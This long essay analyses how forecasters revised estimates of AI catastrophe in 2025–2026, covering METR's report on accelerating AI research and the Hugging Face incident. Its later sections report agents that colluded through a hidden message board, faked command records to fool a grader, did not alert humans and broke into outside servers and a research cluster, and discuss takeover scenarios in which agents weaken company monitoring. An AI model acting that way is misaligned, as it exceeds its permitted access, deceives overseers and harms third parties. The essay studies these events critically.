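These calculations assume his 10% is right, and the agents are weak evidence for changing it. Companies would build capable, obedient agents in almost any future where AI makes money, including the ones that end well. His main scenario also depends on biology, and progress in coding is weak evidence about that. When he asked GPT-5.2, its answer included the point that new viruses still need to be tested by experiment. The answer described the chance of a catastrophic outbreak from one compromised laboratory as "still low, but not negligible".

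He also relied on overlapping opinions. He consulted chatbots and a survey of people in the field, but chatbots learn from text in which those same people argue about the risk. And because he supplied the arguments that raised the chatbots' estimate from 1.5% to 10%, their final answer partly reflected his own opinion.

Given his own view of the danger, the news therefore justified a ratio of between about 2 and 4. Most of the rest of the change corrected an earlier mistake, the kind Carlsmith calls an "oops", and his 10% may well be a better estimate than his 1%.

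#### Liam Robins: 3.38% to 17.42%

Robins's published estimates imply a ratio of 6.0, but they don't measure quite the same thing, because the later one includes superforecasters' estimates of a different event. His independent impression, which is easier to compare, rose from 37.5% to 42.22%, a ratio of only 1.2.

Most of the difference comes from his new method, which multiplied his odds by 5.3, while the change in his impression multiplied them by 1.15.

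Part of the change in method was a response to events. In 2025 he had multiplied his estimate by 0.6 because insiders seemed unworried. Robins reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for the US government to help "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Removing a factor of 0.6 from the odds multiplies them by 1.7. This news can account for at most that increase, since he also thinks he was naive to apply the factor in the first place.

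The year's progress in AI was mostly what he expected. He had already put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 85%. Assuming that doom requires AGI, even certainty that it was coming would have raised his impression of the probability of doom only to 44%. His move from 85% to 95% justified a rise of about four percentage points.

He also halved his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness, from 30% to 15%. That takes a likelihood ratio of 2.4 against the claim, which is a lot for evidence he calls fairly weak. He says his philosophical views had also shifted. In the 2025 debate with Shapira, he had already said that someone could plausibly argue him down to 20% or even 15%, though he wanted to hear from a defender of the claim first. Some of this change probably came from an argument he had heard a year earlier.

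The year's AI incidents were fairly weak evidence about doom, because they made him more worried about AI but also more hopeful that people would respond to it. Evidence with a 60% chance of appearing if doom is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which seems reasonable for a year of mixed news.

His worst double counting was in 2025, when he made three separate adjustments. Superforecasters knew about past failed predictions of doom and knew that insiders were calm, so their low estimates probably already reflected both. The superforecasters' factor of 0.2 alone would have lowered his estimate from 37.5% to 7.5%, but all three factors together lowered it to 3.38%. If the overlap was complete, double counting cut his estimate by more than half.

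Someone with an estimate of 10% who had missed the year's news, and who trusted Robins's reading of it, should move to about 12%. If she used the ratio between his published estimates instead, she would move to 40%. If she had followed the news herself, his revision would give her little reason to move.

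## Does faster AI progress justify a higher estimate?

If faster progress brings superintelligence sooner, a catastrophe becomes more likely by any given date. But the chance that AI *ever* causes one rises only if arriving sooner makes superintelligence more dangerous, or if the progress suggests that people are more likely to build it at all.

Suppose someone is sure that superintelligence will come eventually, and gives it a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it comes. She first puts the chance that it arrives by 2036 at 40%. Her risk by 2036 is then 0.4 × 20% = 8%, and the other 12 percentage points fall later. After a year of rapid progress, she raises the 40% to 70%. Her risk by 2036 rises to 14%, only 6 points remain for later, and the total is still 20%. Whether her answer to an interviewer goes up therefore depends on whether the question is about the risk by 2036 or the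 risk of a catastrophe at any time.

She might also decide that a world with less time to prepare would cope worse, and raise the risk from 20% to 25% for superintelligence that arrives by 2036. Her risk by that date is then 0.7 × 25% = 17.5%, and her eventual risk is 23.5%.

Even that overstates the effect of speed. If she had believed all along that an early arrival was riskier, her eventual risk would have started at 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 20% = 22%, and the news would have added only 1.5 points. The increase equals the probability that shifts from late to early arrival (here 0.3) times the difference in risk between them. It is large only for someone who thinks preparation time matters a great deal. With a 40% risk for an early arrival and 10% for a late one, the same news raises the eventual risk from 22% to 31%.

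### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a good test case because it publishes its revisions and the reasons for them. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve it, causing a rapid rise in AI capability called an intelligence explosion.

| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
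| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 the most likely year, median 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| December 2025 | AI automates all coding | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | AI automates all coding | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | Even odds of arriving before 2029 (Kokotajlo); median about 2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| November 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

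In January 2026 the press reported the December revision as a delay from 2027 to the early 2030s, which overstated how much Kokotajlo had changed his estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had already slipped to 2028 before the scenario came out, and the group kept 2027 because it was still his most likely single year. The December date was also for a different milestone.

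However, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before then.

In April the forecast dates moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) relied mainly on METR's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. They had thought the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but on newer data Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that cut alone makes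 the date about six months earlier, which is perhaps a third of his revision.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies slowed down substantially. By this they meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was a report METR had published five days earlier.

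The large swings in these dates came from changes in one estimate, which is how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research itself. In December 2025 the group decided that this speedup was smaller than they had thought. METR's report was evidence for a larger one.

### Inside Anthropic

The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

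The estimate of a doubling is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable ways of analyzing the data, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

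METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It is confident that Anthropic did not get the extra speed by scaling up training compute (the computing power used to train a model) any faster than before. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it has little confidence in this finding and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

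Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended this in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would make the danger worse. He may well be right, but the redactions leave outsiders little evidence for checking METR's conclusions.

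METR's report deserves real weight. Its researchers had not expected much acceleration, which makes their finding more credible than if they had been looking for it. METR also takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission for access, and Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the team disagreed internally, and METR itself does not treat the doubling as a measured fact.

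METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's smaller number

On 18 November OpenAI published its own, less dramatic figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). *Mother Jones* describes them as richer than the data in METR's report. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch's own estimate for the leading models is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the two periods overlap, so this isn't a clean comparison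 of before and after.

Other measures moved more. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's coding agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of AI a day. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power.

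Researchers at OpenAI find the agents extremely useful, yet the company's overall progress has barely sped up. This can happen because researchers have to wait for experiments to run and new discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones were, so a large gain in one person's output can produce only a small gain for the company. Anthropic and OpenAI may also really differ. Anthropic's 1.9 is above the 1.4 that METR found for all developers together, and OpenAI's 1.2 is below it. For the world as a whole, 1.4 is probably the better starting point.

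### From a doubling to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic project and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, much bigger than the attack on Hugging Face. She starts from the fact that a company's progress comes from two sources, more training compute and better algorithms that get more out of that compute.

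Suppose each source used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles while training compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply three times as much as they did:

2 − ½ = 1½, which is three times ½.

Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra settles on about ten times the labour, as if every researcher at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day that passes outside.

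She points out that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure. In informal polls, the people using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall productivity.

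The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of that increase, it makes total progress 1.24 times as fast. The same steps then give a speed-up of 1.48 for algorithms and about 2.2 for researchers' effective labour, which is impressive but much less than the tenfold speed-up.

Cotra's larger claim is that if better AI speeds up research, the faster research produces better AI, and this cycle keeps compounding, then the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

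The AI Futures Project also relied heavily on METR's central estimate. Lifland and colleagues converted it to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. To get new dates, the group discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's result. In the rest, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

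That is a legitimate way to use a model, but the forecast then comes from a small fraction of the simulations, just after the model has failed. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons it had been wrong and reached no strong conclusions. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 and offer better support, although one extends a chart that Anthropic supplied and another extends self-reports.

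Paul Christiano sounded even more alarmed. *Mother Jones* quotes him as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people, or someone or something will overthrow the government. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, summarises him as predicting a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. He has clearly become more worried about the near future, but we can't say by how much, because "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

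These three warnings are not independent. All three relied heavily on what was happening inside the same few companies, and Cotra and Kokotajlo's group were reacting to the same METR report. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of Cotra's post, and Cotra and Christiano are married. Readers who have already changed their estimate because of METR's report should change it again only for the arguments these people add, such as Cotra's calculation.

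### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was much less alarmed by the same news. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo tried to find out why. They mainly disagreed about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep getting better at AI research using a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data. This feedback loop would run for a long time before slowing down, and might fit ten years of progress into six months.

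Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence supports more. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, that progress will probably accelerate a lot afterwards, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear.

METR's report can't settle this. It shows AI helping people do research faster, with people still in charge. For AI to keep improving itself in a loop that runs without people, the gains from each improvement must also outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one, and experiments must not delay the rest of the work. One year of faster progress is what you would expect either early in such a loop or from a very good research assistant whose benefits level off.

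Comparing dates exaggerates how much Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about speed. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at a little over 50%, which is roughly two and a half to five times as high. If an explosion carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, Erdil's figures would imply a risk of 2% to 4% over that period, and Kokotajlo's a little over 10%. Kokotajlo would reject the 20%, since he expects people to lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. Much of the gap between their estimates of the danger therefore comes from what they think happens after the explosion, and measuring the speed of AI progress provides no evidence about that.

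Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that governments need a serious plan at either probability. That seems right, because a 10% chance is too high to ignore.

### Should the news have been a surprise?

Mowshowitz instead complained that people were astonished by things they should already have known. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), he wrote that large revisions in response to METR's report were probably wise but a sign of an earlier mistake. The AI companies had been saying for months that their models were speeding up research. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

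Mowshowitz himself made only a small revision. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

He is right about anyone who had already read and believed Anthropic's figures. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is tiny compared with METR's uncertainty, and under the rule against foreseeable updates, people who expected an outside check to confirm those figures should have changed their estimates before it did. But many people had good reason not to believe a company's account of its own progress shortly before it sold shares to the public. They learned something new when outsiders checked and broadly agreed. The complaint is also a little unfair to the AI Futures Project, whose previous forecast came out in August, before the Opus 5.5 estimate existed. The project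 could have revised its forecast in September, but a six-week delay is hardly a serious failure.

### Money, compute and messy work

Sceptics doubt that the acceleration will last, or that the tests measure anything that matters. *Mother Jones* argues that recent gains came alongside huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much of it came from AI.

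This could be true even though METR ruled out faster scaling of training compute. Money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments, and a company can spend much more on these while its training runs grow at the old rate. If Imas and Garicano are right, METR's 80% is too high and the speed-up will fade when the spending falls.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. Benjamin Todd suggested this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring of 2026, when the company's scores first jumped. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index, and a company that copies what works elsewhere can improve faster than the leader for a while. Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have made one unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. METR's later work is evidence against the compute explanation but is consistent with catching up.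 The lower figure for all developers is about what catching up would produce, although METR says the difference could also arise because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most detailed objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared AI's time horizons on standard tests with its performance on real work at Google and OpenAI. At a success rate of 80%, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from test scores gives horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

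This is strong evidence that the tests overstate what AI can do, but weaker evidence about when superintelligence will come. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the real-world horizon doubled every four months, the gap would close in about 20 months. Naam knows this, so he bases his case on growth. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. If people give harder work to a better assistant, its success rate can stay flat even as the assistant gets much better. Four months is also a short time to measure a trend.

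Both objections are about when superintelligence arrives. If money runs out or real work proves hard to automate, it will arrive later. That lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2030, but not the eventual risk, unless the delay leaves us better prepared.

### Does speed make superintelligence more dangerous?

The usual argument that faster progress justifies a higher estimate is that safety work takes time. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also expect that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself.

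OpenAI argued the opposite in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and published in September. The company said that fast progress also provides the means to counter its own risks, because an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and better AI could protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents.

Faster progress helps only if safety research speeds up more than the rest of AI research does. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and safety researchers finish 2 units of work a year, so that 10 units are ready when it arrives. If AI then doubles the speed of all research, superintelligence arrives in two and a half years, researchers finish 4 units a year, and 10 units are still ready. If the rest of AI research doubles in speed but safety research speeds up by only half, to 3 units a year, 7.5 units are ready.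 If safety research triples in speed instead, 15 units are ready.

The evidence so far suggests that AI speeds up safety research less than capabilities research. The doubling METR measured applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29% of the time at building the environments in which developers train and test models. Deciding whether a model has the right goals is closer to the work that AI does badly, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check against. When OpenAI's researchers described where the ideas behind its recent GPT-6 models had come from, those working on safety and on post-training credited people with all the main ones, while some of those working on pretraining said they had developed solutions together with an agent. These are a few people's recollections,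 but they are consistent with the other evidence.

Companies can partly make up for this by choosing where the effort goes. At OpenAI, the recorded working week of safety and alignment staff grew by 77% between January and September, which the company attributes partly to the Hugging Face attack in July. If a company really had ten times as much research labour as before, it could put most of the extra into safety and still develop its models as fast as it did in 2025. But it wouldn't have to do this, and its competitors would be tempted not to.

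Some preparation doesn't speed up when AI progress does. AI can draft a treaty in seconds, but countries still have to negotiate it, and a new law needs votes and inspectors. People also can't gain years of experience with slightly weaker systems in a few months, because some failures only show up after long use.

An early arrival is therefore probably more dangerous than a late one, and people who had assumed the same risk whatever the date should raise their estimate of the eventual risk somewhat. People who already thought an early arrival was more dangerous have less reason to change theirs. For example, someone might put the risk at 30% for an early arrival and 20% for a late one. If METR's report leads her to shift ten percentage points of probability from late to early, her estimate of the eventual risk rises by one percentage point.

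## Does the behaviour of current AI systems raise or lower the estimate?

The speed of progress mostly affects when superintelligence arrives. The behaviour of today's systems is evidence about what happens after that, because it shows what current training methods produce. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting site Hugging Face while taking a test. Some people took the attack as confirmation of pessimists' predictions, and others blamed a badly run test. There is also a respectable argument that the attack should have made us less worried.

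### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a piece of software with a specific security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden text known as a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did instead, and describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk works with Cotra at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

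Many of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the attack, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

An agent stuck on a task found that it could leave messages for other agents by creating folders in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and took it to mean that a grader would check *how* they had got the flag. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the grader worked.

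OpenAI's grader made no such check. The agents could have submitted their calculated flags and got full marks without attacking anyone.

They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and got a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

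The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent's reasoning ended with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no cases of an agent doing so. A few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, because that would mean manipulating a real person.

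About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents developed this method to deceive the automated grader, and they rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. That finding is uncertain because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Copies of the same model had joined the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

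### Misalignment, as predicted

Before the investigation, Cotra thought a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists five things she got wrong, including the number of agents, their willingness to fail their own tasks to help the group, and their efforts to falsify records. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test to make it pass. Compared with that, she writes, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

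Her 50% describes how far AI behaviour has moved, and isn't a probability. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of it within six months. The operation could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled AI development there.

The attack is evidence for two steps of the main argument for a high estimate. One is that training produces goals developers didn't intend. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then rewarded this behaviour. The other is that power is useful for most goals. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour found that 66 had shown interest in getting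 shared infrastructure or passwords beyond what their own task required. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. Still, hundreds of agents gained access to other people's computers in pursuit of a goal as modest as passing a test.

#### Geoffrey Irving's 50%

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He states the figure there without conditions, though elsewhere he has given 50% as the risk *if* someone creates superintelligence. The unconditional and conditional risks are close for him because he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

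He explained his reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in late June, before the attack. Current models cheat and deceive in small ways, and he sees no strong argument that a slightly misaligned model would become good once it could do something much worse. Developers can still judge most of what their models do because the models remain below human level in many ways. Once models pass that level, developers will no longer fully understand the behaviour they are rewarding, and things could change suddenly.

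Dario Amodei disagreed with Irving about this when they both worked at OpenAI. Around 2018 Amodei argued that if you train a model on good behaviour and then scale it up, the good behaviour will carry over. Irving has seen a case where it didn't. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When researchers trained it to write poetry as well, it still gave inoffensive answers to questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

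Companies hope to get round the problem by having AI systems check one another's work. Irving describes an experiment that shows how this can go wrong. Two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who hadn't seen the solution. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, even if the honest debater suspected there was one. A superintelligent AI could win the same way against an equally capable critic, and nobody has a good solution.

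Rohin Shah, who worked with Irving at DeepMind, is more hopeful. He argues that companies mostly train models on tasks that take up to a week or a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be a useful strategy, so models won't learn it. Irving answers that a plan lasting years can be split into pieces that each take less than a week. The Hugging Face agents later did something like this on a small scale. When one agent was running out of its computing budget, it handed its notes to another with the same task and more budget, which then directed hundreds of others.

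Irving says his 50% isn't precise. It reflects several unresolved basic debates about AI, which he doesn't expect anyone to resolve before it is too late to change course. That is a good reason for caution, but it gives little support for choosing 50% over 20%, since someone who finds the same debates unresolved could defend either number.

### A badly run test

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who call themselves long-standing supporters of technological progress, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say that training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. They compare such tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype aircraft until something breaks. They see no clear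 evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

Security professionals have reacted similarly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts think the known incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic.

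OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. When it gave its models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. It had that kind of monitoring in July but wasn't running it on these tests.

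But a hundredfold reduction is less comforting when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the number of attackers had also fallen a hundredfold, there would still have been seven instead of 700, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

Nobody needs to attribute free will to the agents, and the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on it. A model that was rewarded in training for undetected cheating and then cheated on a larger scale is almost exactly what pessimists mean by misalignment. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

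The comparison with test flights also fails in one respect. A prototype that crashes doesn't endanger passengers on other planes, but the danger in Cotra's scenario begins inside an AI company, among models the public never uses. Good behaviour by the released products does little to reduce that danger.

The first two readings mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how hard it will be to fix. Better-isolated computers and better monitoring would have prevented this attack. Whether they would stop a more capable system depends on whether training can remove the underlying behaviour. The independent investigation didn't cover that question, nor did it cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026)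 lists similar questions that METR wants outside researchers to answer after such incidents.

### A warning while the damage is small

Noah Smith made the argument for the third reading months before the attack. He told Shapira, in the interview about his rise to 10%, that people don't really understand a big danger until a small version of it happens. His example was fertiliser that can be made into explosives. Anyone could have calculated how powerful it was, he said, but American authorities only began to watch for suspicious purchases after Timothy McVeigh's bombing. Smith's greatest fear had been that an AI would be powerful enough to destroy us before we understood the danger, and each smaller accident makes that less likely.

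Geoffrey Hinton expects the same effect from the AI "Chernobyl" he has predicted.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It now requires its staff to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever it trains or tests them with tools, and it held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Other pauses and political promises followed.

The events before the attack are less encouraging. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. Security staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, but those in charge didn't know how important the message board was and let testing resume. The agents had a new board within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice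 and act on several warnings. A warning shot helps only if someone recognises it, and OpenAI did so only after its agents had attacked another business.

Cotra thinks this incident could be the last clear warning, because later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the signs of the problem without fixing it. The Hugging Face agents weren't trying very hard to fool people, but she thinks they could easily have done so if that had been their aim.

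Smith's other reason for welcoming disobedience was that an agent might refuse to help a murderer, much as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov helped to prevent a nuclear retaliation. The attack gives this argument little support, because the agents that disobeyed OpenAI were far too willing to obey one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The few agents that refused to join behaved more like Petrov, but more than 90% of the agents on the message board took part once the attack was under way.

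### How far the attack should move an estimate

Someone whose estimate is 10% might start by assuming, crudely, that a catastrophe will happen if alignment is hard and won't if it is easy. She thinks the chance of an incident like this by now was 90% if alignment is hard and still 60% if it is easy, because careless testing could also cause one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises her estimate to 14.3%.

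This also determines what she should have done if nothing had happened. Before the attack, her overall chance of seeing such an incident was

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63%.

In the other 37% of cases, her estimate would have fallen to 0.01 / 0.37 = 2.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average to her original 10%, as they must.

Incidents and their absence can't both be bad news. If a pessimist would have dismissed a quiet year by saying the agents were only biding their time, he isn't entitled to raise his estimate after an eventful one. An optimist who takes a quiet year as proof of safety can't also find an attack reassuring because it taught a useful lesson. And if incidents make Smith less worried, a long period without any should make him more worried.

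However, a lack of observed misbehaviour can become less reassuring as AI improves. If misaligned systems get good enough at hiding, they will look as well behaved as aligned ones, and a year without incidents will not be evidence either way. It would be evidence of misalignment only if misaligned systems looked better behaved than aligned ones. That could happen if aligned systems make clumsy mistakes that a careful deceiver would avoid, but in that case seeing a few such mistakes should be reassuring.

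The rise to 14.3% is probably too large, because people may solve a hard problem or fail at an easy one. Suppose hard and easy alignment are equally likely, and the risk of catastrophe is 18% if it is hard and 2% if it is easy. The average is still 10%. The attack raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 60%, which makes the risk

0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 2% = 11.6%.

Now suppose the attack frightens people into taking precautions that reduce the risk in the hard case from 18% to 15%. The total becomes

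0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2% = 9.8%,

slightly less than before the attack. A fairly small improvement in how people respond is enough to cancel the bad news about alignment.

But if she had expected this response, she should have included it in her starting estimate. That estimate would then have been about 8.7%, and the attack would have *raised* it to 9.8%. For someone who foresaw the response, an incident should lower the estimate only if going without a warning would be very dangerous. In this example, if alignment is hard, the risk would have to be above 41% without a warning, compared with 15% with one. Smith might accept a figure like that, since he worries so much about being taken by surprise. Most people who call the attack a blessing in disguise probably haven't considered whether they accept it too.

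These inputs are only illustrations, but reasonable inputs are unlikely to change a person's estimate much unless that person was certain in June that today's agents could never organise themselves or falsify records.

### How much is good behaviour worth?

Most discussion of AI behaviour is about failures, but the successes are evidence too. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of AI catastrophe above 10%, yet calls the risk from current models low. In August, Anthropic also rated as low the risk of its models becoming misaligned in a way that led them to exploit a powerful organisation's systems, International Business Times reports. It said it was less confident in that assessment than before.

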